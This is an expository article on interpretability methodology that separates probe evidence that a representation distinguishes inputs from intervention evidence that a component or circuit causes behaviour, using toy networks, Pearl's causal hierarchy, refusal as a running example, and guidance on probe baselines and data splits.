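# Telling Apart Two Claims in Interpretability Research: A Representation Separates Task Inputs, or a Circuit Causes the Behaviour

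## What it means to separate inputs and what it means to cause a behaviour

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by looking inside the network. Researchers record the numbers that a model computes between input and output, search them for patterns, and test what those patterns do. Many findings begin with a comparison. For example, a researcher might run a language model on true and false statements and find that some internal quantity differs between the two groups. This shows that information about truth is present somewhere in the network, but not that the quantity is the mechanism by which the model tells truth from falsehood. Finding out whether any later computation depends on that information takes a different experiment.

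### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Training fixes the model's weights. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and the input, so they change from prompt to prompt.

Researchers call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Two kinds of component work on it. An attention head moves information between positions: it computes how much weight to give each token so far, then copies a weighted mixture of what it finds there into the current position. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a wide layer of simple units, or neurons, and back again. Each component reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight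 matrix and writes to it by adding its result. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, the stream at any depth is therefore just a sum:

h(L) = h(0) + Attn(1) + MLP(1) + … + Attn(L) + MLP(L)

Here h(0) is the vector for the original token, Attn(k) is the combined output of the attention heads in layer k, and MLP(k) is the output of that layer's MLP block. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

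Single neurons are hard to explain because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which in practice are mostly directions in activation space. They often find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and matters causally to it, and they warn that many of the directions sparse autoencoders find may be non-causal. A researcher who names one of these directions after the texts that activate it has tested only whether it predicts the concept.

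### The tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training set, the property is decodable from those activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method's weakness to training the model and the probe separately. The model is trained first and only supplies activations to the probe, so the probe's accuracy does not show whether the property affects the model's predictions.

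The other tools change the model's activations while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to see what the model loses. Steering adds a direction to the residual stream at a chosen strength to see how the output changes. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation substituted in, and measures how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this across components maps where the model handles the landmark.

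What we learn from copying an activation between runs depends on the direction of the copy. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why the results can differ. If component C is active only when both A and B are, noising either one breaks C, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores C, but noising only one does not break it because the other is still active.

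These experiments usually measure the output by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", so the measure is the logit of Mary minus the logit of John. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an average of about 3.5 for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. At that difference, the right name is about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure for its finer control, part of which is that the subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises both names equally. However, the difference shrinks just as much when crude damage pushes the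 two scores together as when the model loses the relevant information.

### Three claims

A *task slice* is a subset of inputs that share a property, such as the same task, prompt format or outcome. A *separation claim* is the claim that some internal quantity takes different values on different task slices, so that a classifier can use it to tell the slices apart. A *use claim* is the claim that changing that quantity changes the model's behaviour in the way we would expect from what the quantity represents. A *circuit claim* is the claim that a named set of components and connections produces a behaviour.

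A good probe result is enough to support the claim that a representation separates inputs. Claims that the model uses the representation, or that a circuit causes the behaviour, need interventions. Even the definition of a circuit depends on interventions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts a small part of the network as a circuit if it can do most of what the whole model does on the task, and adds that the result depends on the search method.

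### A network with three units

A network small enough to work by hand shows how far these claims can come apart. Each input has a label y, which is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Inside the network, units a and b both equal y, and unit g always equals 1. The output is

output = 2·a·g

which comes to 2y on every input. Read the output as the logit for "+1" minus the logit for "−1". The network is then always right, with a logit difference of 2 in favour of the correct answer. The table gives what a researcher would find by testing each unit alone.

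| Unit | Accuracy of a probe on the unit | Output with the unit at zero | Output with the unit at its average | Output with the unit patched from an input with the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100% | 0 | 0 | −2y |
| b | 100% | 2y | 2y | 2y |
| g | 50% (chance) | 0 | 2y | 2y |

The probe on b is perfect, but setting b to zero or any other value does not change the output, because b does not appear in the formula for the output. A separation claim about b is therefore true even though a use claim about it is false.

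Unit g is the reverse case. A probe on g can do no better than guess, since g is the same on every input, but zeroing it leaves the network with no answer. The damage isn't specific to this task. If the network also had a second label z, a unit c that equals z, and a second output 2·c·g, zeroing g would wipe out both tasks. The network needs g to produce any answer, as a calculator needs its battery, but g doesn't compute the answer.

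Only *a* both separates the inputs and carries the answer. Replacing its value with the value from an input with the other label makes the network give that input's answer.

A researcher who could only use zeroing could not tell a from g, because zeroing either one reduces the logit difference from 2 to 0. Averaging and patching do distinguish them, because both methods replace g's value of 1 with another 1. The same thing happens in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that respond to the change of person, but misses any component that determines that the answer is a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. So whether g belongs to the circuit depends partly on the intervention. A researcher who zeroes everything outside the circuit has to keep both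 a and g to preserve the answer, while one who uses averages can keep only a.

Steering shows why the use claim includes the words "in the way its content predicts". Subtracting 2 from g changes the output to −2y, which flips every answer even though g holds no information about y. We can distinguish g from a by fixing the unit's value and varying the input. With a fixed at +1, the network answers "+1" to every input, as the content of a predicts. Fixing g at −1 makes the network answer every input incorrectly, but its answer still varies with y.

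The result for b is reliable only because we can see the wiring. If the output were instead 2·g·sign(a + b), taking the sign of zero as zero, zeroing either a or b alone would change nothing, because the other would remain. Zeroing both would make the output zero. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that, in trained models, unchanged performance after the removal of some information does not establish that the model was not using it, since a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

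Makelov and colleagues built a similar network and defined formal terms for its parts. It turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and weights them by (0, 2, 1), so that it returns x. The first unit is *causally disconnected*, like b, meaning that no value it could take changes the output. The third carries the signal, like a. The second is *dormant*, which means that swapping in its values from other inputs leaves the output much as it was, while some value outside that range would change it substantially. Unit g is also dormant by this definition, but zeroing it would change the output because it sits at 1 and multiplies everything. Zeroing their dormant unit has no effect because it is already 0.

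### Why unused information stays readable

An unused copy of the label, like unit b, can arise in a transformer without any special arrangement, even though a network has no obvious reason to compute a label twice. Suppose an early component writes y into the residual stream along two directions, and a later head reads only one of them. Because the stream is a running sum, the other copy is still there at the last layer, and a probe anywhere in between will find it. Elhage and colleagues state that, in general, information added to the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. Information that the model does use also stays readable after the last component that reads it. A claim that the model uses the information can therefore be true at one layer and false ten layers later, even though the probe's accuracy does not change.

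Some of the information that persists in a representation may never have been useful to the model. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the model's task, although models with smaller representations were less prone to this. MLP blocks also have room for unused information because their hidden layer has more dimensions than their output. Makelov and colleagues note that an MLP block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations, three quarters of the total, therefore cannot affect the block's output, but a probe on those activations can use all of them.

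Limited room in the residual stream creates some pressure to clear out leftover information. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. They saw hints that some heads and neurons remove old information by writing its negative. Researchers have to measure how much of a given model's stream is leftover information.

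Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that information in a trained model can affect the output while being hard to decode, and can be easy to decode without affecting the output. They trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count between one and ten black shapes, and it reached 100% accuracy. They then ran it on an image with two shapes and on a copy with one shape erased. Patching the remaining shape's token from the first run into the second at a middle layer changed the model's count from 1 to 2, even though that shape looks the same in both images. Linear probes recovered the total count only weakly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes on the shape tokens exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. Probes on the classification token, an extra token from which the model takes its answer,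 were above 90% by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers.

The final-layer result is a clear real-world case of unit b. After the last attention layer, no path leads from a shape token to the answer, regardless of what a probe can read from that token. The middle-layer result is less extreme than unit g. The probe had to identify one of ten counts from a single randomly chosen token, with about 750 training images, while the patch only had to change the model's answer from 1 to 2. The patches were also imprecise on harder images. With one shape left out of four, no combination Huang and Chang tried restored the count to 4. The middle-layer tokens probably carry a rough count that can shift the model's answer but is too imprecise for the probe to identify the exact number.

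In larger models, the gap is mostly that a representation separates inputs without a matching causal effect on behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model, a probe performs at its ceiling in every layer, while the effect of intervening is concentrated around layer 5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites work by Konrad and colleagues in which a linear probe could read the moral framing of a question from a model's activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features that a truth probe reads in a Gemma model from Google are mostly not the ones that drive the model's true-or-false answers.

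### Two research traditions

Probing and circuit analysis developed in research communities that had little contact for some years. Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when researchers in language processing began training classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties they contained. Within three years, others had applied the idea to translation systems and sentence encoders. Researchers in this tradition studied what a representation contains, and by Belinkov's account the early work largely assumed that the model used whatever the probe found. The circuits tradition started in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight influential pixels, and the work extended to language models in 2021. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024),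 many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, often out of concern about the risks of AI, and until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, while established researchers complained that they were rediscovering old methods. Intervention was never exclusive to one community, since activation patching dates from two 2020 papers that predate the circuits work on language. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method, while Barez and colleagues hold that probing alone does not qualify, so the word "mechanistic" in a paper's title does not show which claim its experiments support.

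## Wording the claim so that evidence can match it

A researcher who writes "layer 12 is where the model decides to refuse" could mean that a probe on layer 12 predicts refusals, that editing layer 12 changes how often the model refuses, or that nothing outside layer 12 could have produced the refusals. No single experiment measures all three, so the first step, before choosing a method, is to write down which quantity is meant. Statisticians call this the *estimand*, the quantity whose exact value would answer the question. One example is the accuracy of a linear probe for refusal on layer 12, measured on held-out prompts. "The role of layer 12 in refusal" doesn't qualify because no measurement would settle its value.

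### Refusal at three levels

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts estimands into computer scientist Judea Pearl's three categories of association, intervention and counterfactual. Its running example is refusal, where a chat model declines a request. Let x be the prompt, h the activations at some layer, and y the response, with y = 1 for a refusal and y = 0 for compliance.

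An association question asks whether h predicts y when the researcher only watches the model run:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If knowing a layer's activations changes the probability of a refusal, a researcher can write that refusal is decodable from that layer. Probes give this kind of evidence, and so do lists of the texts that activate a feature. Joshi and colleagues hold that this evidence does not justify writing "the model represents refusal here" or "this layer computes refusal".

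An intervention question asks what happens when the researcher overwrites h with a chosen value h* and lets the rest of the network run. Pearl's "do" marks a value that someone set, as opposed to one that someone observed:

p(y | do(h = h*)) ≠ p(y)

This supports the claim that intervening on h changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that h is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training). The quantity is also an average over prompts. If ablating a component lowers the refusal rate from 100% to 60%, the model still refuses six prompts in ten without it, so calling the component "necessary for refusal" would be wrong for most of the prompts tested.

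A counterfactual question is about a single recorded run. For example, if the model received prompt x₀, computed activations h₀ and complied with a harmful request, the question is which activations would have made it refuse.

Find h* such that y[h ← h*](x₀) = 1

An answer supports the claim that, with this change, the model would have refused in that one run. It doesn't show what the same change would do on any other prompt.

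Evidence at one level does not support a claim at the next level up. The claim that a representation separates task inputs belongs at the level of association, while claims that the model uses the representation or that a circuit causes the behaviour belong at the level of intervention or above.

Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable in current practice. Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps: infer the background conditions behind the observed run, change the variable of interest, and run the system forward under the same conditions. In their view, activation patching performs only the second step, because the other two need a structural model (equations for how each variable depends on the others).

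This looks too pessimistic for raw activations, since the network's weights are those equations. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) treats a small network as a structural model whose only background condition is the input, and carries out all three steps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes it as standard in the field to treat a network and its input distribution as a structural causal model. A researcher who has the prompt and fixes any random sampling can answer the question for that prompt by rerunning the model with h set to h*. Joshi and colleagues' own coding guide lists patching on a single prompt as counterfactual evidence. However, the weights contain no equation for a human concept. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no answer until someone shows which activations amount to recognising harm.

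Authors who use the word "counterfactual" should also say which sense they mean. One of the two abstracts of *Position* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, explains counterfactuals as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples. Whether such predictions hold is a question about generalisation, which rerunning the original prompt cannot answer.

### Whether the evidence settles the answer

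An author can ask a question at the right level and still lack the evidence to answer it. Suppose that half of all prompts are harmful, and that the model refuses 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest. A direction h has the value 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on the others. A researcher who only observes the model finds a refusal rate of 90% when h = 1, compared with 50% overall.

Two wirings would produce these observations. If later layers read h when they compute the response, setting h to 1 on every prompt raises the refusal rate to 0.9. If they read another copy of the same information, h has no effect, like unit b in the three-unit network, and setting it to 1 leaves the rate at 0.5. The estimand p(y = 1 | do(h = 1)) is therefore either 0.9 or 0.5, and probing cannot show which.

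Hypotheses that we cannot tell apart using the available evidence form an *equivalence class*. An estimand is *identifiable* if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class. Here, observation alone is enough to identify how well h predicts refusal, but not the effect of changing h.

Running the intervention narrows the class of networks that fit the evidence. A result of 0.9 rules out the idle copy, but not a network in which a second component would trigger refusal just as well. The result therefore establishes that "this component can cause refusal" but not that "this is the component that causes refusal." *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether the field's usual criteria ever guarantee a unique explanation.

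The size of the class depends on what the researcher can do to the model. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Patching, for example, cannot distinguish models that respond identically to the patches tried. Many different sets of features can score about equally well on a sparse autoencoder's training objective, so a good score doesn't show that the features are the model's own units.

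*Dead Salmons* usefully separates these two problems. One is a mismatch between the estimand and the claim, as when a researcher measures decodability but reports that the network computes the concept. Rewording the claim fixes this. The other is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Only further experiments or a narrower set of admissible explanations can reduce it.

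### What common verbs assert

Few interpretability papers state an estimand, so readers have to infer it from the verb. Joshi and colleagues wrote a codebook that assigns common terms to the levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. They put "predicts" under association, "mediates" under intervention, and "encodes", "controls" and "the circuit" under counterfactuals, the top level. The table lists the claim each wording makes and the evidence that would support it.

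| Wording | What the author asserts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "h predicts refusal" | h and refusal vary together on the tested inputs | A probe that works on held-out inputs |
| "h affects refusal" | Changing h changes the refusal rate | Ablation, patching or steering |
| "h mediates refusal" | Harmful prompts change h, and that change produces at least part of the change in refusal | Patching h between harmful and harmless prompts |
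| "h controls refusal" | Setting h moves refusal up or down as intended | Steering at several strengths, with other behaviours measured as well |
| "h encodes refusal" | Weak reading: h carries information about refusal. Strong reading: the model also uses h as that information | Weak: a probe. Strong: a probe, plus interventions whose effects fit the content |
| "S is the circuit for refusal" | The components in S produce refusal, and no different set explains it as well | Tests of S alone and of the model without S, plus a search for rivals |

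"Encodes" causes the most trouble because both readings are common. Many authors mean only that a probe can recover the information. Philosophers of representation usually require more. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a state can share a great deal of information with something in the world without representing it. To count as a representation, the state must be used by later operations in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and it must be able to misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses similar criteria from the philosopher Harding. It drops the requirement that a representation can be mistaken but keeps a condition on use that is close to Harding's.

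"Controls" is a safe verb for describing an effect on behaviour, but a risky one for describing a concept. If adding a direction makes a model more polite, the researcher has found a way to control how politely the model behaves. This doesn't establish the stronger claim that the model has a politeness variable, because the direction may mix several concepts or act through a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. Claims that a component does a particular job, such as "this head performs subtraction", are even stronger. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns that such a description may be unjustified even when a head matters to the behaviour, carries decodable information and has an effect that researchers can remove and restore.

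"The circuit" is a stronger claim than "a circuit" because it implies that there is only one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires several results before calling the evidence for a circuit strong: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Even these results would support "a circuit" better than "the circuit". Other texts are much less careful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that activation patching allows "definitive causal claims" and leads to "rigorous causal proof". A patching result is causal, but it establishes only the effect of one substitution, on the prompts tested, as measured by one metric.

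Vaguer wording doesn't solve the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the circuit claims that different defensible analyses produced for the same model and task. The claim changed in 73% of pairs of analyses, and in 39.5% even when it was reduced to a choice between two options.

Negative results need careful wording too. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes that a failed test should support only "not established", since the information could act through a different direction, a nonlinear code or an untested component. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* adds that interventions can entirely miss some redundant causes. A failed ablation test can therefore support "ablating h did not change refusal on these prompts", but not "the model does not use h".

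### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, did the main coding under human oversight. It rated each claim twice on a scale where 1 is association, 2 is intervention and 3 is counterfactual. The method level is the rating for what the procedure can establish, and the claim level is the rating for what the wording means. The gap is the claim level minus the method level, or zero if that is negative. "Encodes" counts as level 3, so a claim with that verb has a gap of two if it rests on probing (level 1) and one if it rests on patching (level 2). Hedging did not lower the score, so "may encode" also counted as level 3.

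Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 had a gap (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 76 claims and two levels for 23. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so shortage of space does not explain the gaps. Circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose gap rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the", the overall rate fell to 47.0%. They stress that they measured how a reader could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

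The share of claims with a gap depends heavily on who does the coding. When seven language models classified the same claims with the same codebook, it ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 found 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt, without the tools and human oversight of the first round. The seven models' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.66 on the method level and 0.56 on the claim level, below the threshold of 0.6 set in advance. All seven chose the same claim level for only 34.4% of claims. People adjudicated only about 25 claims, so nobody knows how closely a panel of human experts would match these numbers.

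Some of the codebook's choices are also debatable. It scores "the circuit", when based on patching, as a jump from intervention to counterfactual. Yet elsewhere in the same appendices, Joshi and colleagues explain that moving from "a circuit exists" to "this is the only one" is not a mismatch of levels, because the claim lacks evidence against the alternatives. Their checklist for authors also files "X encodes Y" under association, so an author could follow it in reporting a probe result with "encodes" and still receive the largest possible gap under the codebook. "About half" is a reasonable summary of how many claims a reader could take too strongly, but it partly measures disagreement about what the verbs mean. Authors can avoid that disagreement by defining the verb where they first use it.

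### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to go further and state what has to be true for the experiment to support the claim. They take the practice from econometrics. An economist who reports that a training scheme raised wages has to explain why the people who joined would otherwise have earned about the same as those who did not. Readers may reject the assumption, but they know where to aim. Lin and Liu ask for five things:

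1. The abstract states whether the paper claims a cause or an association.
2. If it claims a cause, the abstract names the identification strategy, meaning the argument by which the experiment singles out that cause.
3. A numbered section in the main text lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions shift if it fails, or name a finding that would count against it.
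5. The authors discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

Their own abstract asks for less on the fourth point, requiring authors to stress "at least one" assumption.

The proposal rests on the argument that validation differs from identification. A validation metric measures what changed when the researcher intervened, while an identification assumption is the reason to treat that change as evidence for one mechanism rather than another. A large patching effect, for example, supports a claim about a particular pathway only if the patch did not work through another, normally dormant pathway, and the size of the effect cannot rule that out. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature can show that the feature affects the output, but not that it is a basic unit of the model. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder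 were missing from a smaller one.

Lin and Liu apply the norm to the 2023 paper in which Wang and colleagues described a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Under the norm, Wang and colleagues would have declared three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching does not switch on parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu criticise the paper for not addressing the worry about parallel pathways. This is a little unfair, since by Lin and Liu's own account, Makelov and colleagues raised that worry a year later. But declaring the assumption would have given critics something to test from the start.

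To show that the gap is widespread, Lin and Liu audited ten papers, chosen to span circuit discovery, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction (testing whether a network's internal states match the variables of a simpler algorithm) and probing. A single coder searched the main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions informally. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the causal claim, though three offered a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so in part. The other two kept metrics and assumptions separate, and both were critiques of existing methods.

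In a second audit, two coders reviewed 30 papers, and again no paper received credit for a dedicated section. Lin and Liu counted 19 papers that substituted a validation metric for an assumption when they settled the coders' disagreements strictly, and 26 when they settled them permissively. The coders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.43 on substitution and only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

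This larger audit is much weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research strand, but not the main text, where a section on assumptions would appear, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they coded abstracts, yet they call the absence of such sections their robust finding. Their evidence about full texts comes from ten hand-picked papers read by one person. They also argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, since clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. But the low agreement could equally mean that abstracts contain too little to judge, or that the coding rules were vague. As Lin and Liu point out, the argument that a causal claim needs assumptions doesn't depend on either audit.

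The proposal appears to have drawn no published reply, but Lin and Liu answer three objections in advance. The first is that interpretability is engineering and needs no causal theory. They reply that the norm applies only to papers that use causal language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that the interventions already rest on these assumptions, even if nobody writes them down. The third, that authors would paste in boilerplate, is harder to dismiss, and they can only ask reviewers to watch for it. Naming a result that would count against the claim is probably the best protection, because a vague answer is easy to spot.

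Others have proposed similar rules. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask authors to name the estimand, compare the level of the method with the level of the claim, list the alternatives they have not ruled out, and state where the result applies. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes "mechanism cards", short appendices that state which parts of a mechanism the assumptions determine uniquely and which they determine only up to an equivalence class. None of these rules specifies how large an effect has to be. Barez and colleagues note that the thresholds for success in their own evaluation framework may lack theoretical grounding.

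### One sentence, rewritten

The table rewords the sentence "The model encodes refusal in a direction at layer 12, which is the mechanism that makes it decline harmful requests" to match evidence at each of Pearl's levels. The results are invented.

| Evidence | What the author can write |
|---|---|
| Association | A linear probe on layer 12 predicts whether the model refuses with 94% accuracy on held-out English prompts. The probe may be detecting the topic of the prompt, and we did not test whether the model uses this direction. |
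| Intervention | Removing the direction at layer 12 lowered the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts from 96% to 31%. Removing a random direction, with an edit of the same size, lowered it to 94%. We did not test jailbreaks or look for other directions with the same effect. |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this jailbreak prompt. When we reran it with the same random seed and added the direction at layer 12, the model refused. We make no claim about other prompts. |

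Each version drops "encodes" and "the mechanism", and names the measurement, the inputs and at least one thing the author has not shown. An author with all three results could write that the direction predicts refusal and affects it on the prompts tested. To write "the mechanism", the author would also have to say which rival explanations the experiments could have detected, and report having looked for them and found none.

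## Testing whether a representation really separates the task slices

A probe that predicts refusals from layer 12 with 94% accuracy may be detecting the prompt's topic, its length or the dataset it came from. To rule these out, a researcher defines the slices, splits the data so that related examples stay together, and trains the probe. The researcher then compares the probe with baselines and repeats the test within each slice and on new slices, because a probe can pass one of these checks and fail the next.

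### Defining the slices

The definition of the task slices should name the property that distinguishes them and list everything else that differs between them. If two properties always occur together, a probe's accuracy cannot show which one the probe has found.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, built such a case to mirror common practice. They ran the language model Qwen3-14B on 250 problems from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the "reasoning mode" with 100% accuracy in cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation), well above its accuracy on shuffled labels (p < 0.0002). But each mode came from a single benchmark, so a probe that separates the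 modes also separates the benchmarks. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, and αNLI offers two answer options while the others offer four.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove three things from the activations: the benchmark of origin, the number of options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation. That conclusion is too strong, because in their data the benchmark of origin is the same label as the reasoning mode. Removing it subtracts each benchmark's average activation, which is also each mode's average, so a linear probe would fall to about chance even if the model represented reasoning modes. They acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version that removes only option count and length to future work. The experiment does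 show that the probe's original 100% accuracy is not evidence of reasoning modes, because this design would produce it with or without them. Testing for reasoning modes requires examples of all three kinds of reasoning in the same format and vocabulary.

### Keeping related examples together

Many interpretability datasets consist of matched pairs or sentences built from one template. If a random split puts one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe is no longer tested on new material and can exploit the text they share.

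Leakage usually raises the score, but it can also lower it. In the data for *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example appears in two versions, one where the context conflicts with the model's memory and one where it does not. With a random split by row, a probe at layer 8 scored 24.4% on held-out rows, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because each test row had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised layer 8's score to 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. The leaky score would therefore have been an unreliable basis for choosing a layer.

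What has to stay together depends on what could leak:

- **Pairs.** *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps both prompts of a pair on the same side of the split. It also calculates the scaling of the activations from the training set alone.
- **Words.** *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) splits by dictionary form, so if "body" is in the training set, neither "body" nor "bodies" appears in the test set.
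- **Templates.** *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out one of eight scenario types at a time, with all of its templates.

The stricter split sometimes makes almost no difference. When *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) kept all variants of each base problem in the same part of the data, its error-detecting probes' scores changed by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. This rules out memorised problems as the explanation for the probes' near-perfect detection.

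Choosing the layer or probe settings by their test scores is another form of leakage. The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, which splits the training data again and uses those splits to choose the layer and settings.

### Training the probe and comparing it with baselines

The simplest baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A second baseline, the probe's accuracy on shuffled labels, is needed because activations have so many dimensions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained linear probes with 8,192 inputs on only 100 examples, and a probe of that size can fit almost any labelling of its training data. The researchers therefore scored the probes only on held-out examples and reran the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels.

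A shuffled-label test shows whether a score could be luck. It does not show how much of the work the probe did for itself. For that, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the *control task*. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared. Since the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

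selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

This is a property of a probe and differs from the specificity of an intervention. The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
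| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes tag almost equally well, but the large MLP can also memorise random tags for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo's representations encode. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may arise because the probe can identify words more easily from it.

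More flexible probes give weaker evidence about the model because they can compute things that the model has not. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in the input. Suppose a layer stores two independent facts, a and b, each +1 or −1, along separate directions, and a researcher probes for their product. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. A small MLP can get all four right by multiplying a by b itself, even if the model never does.

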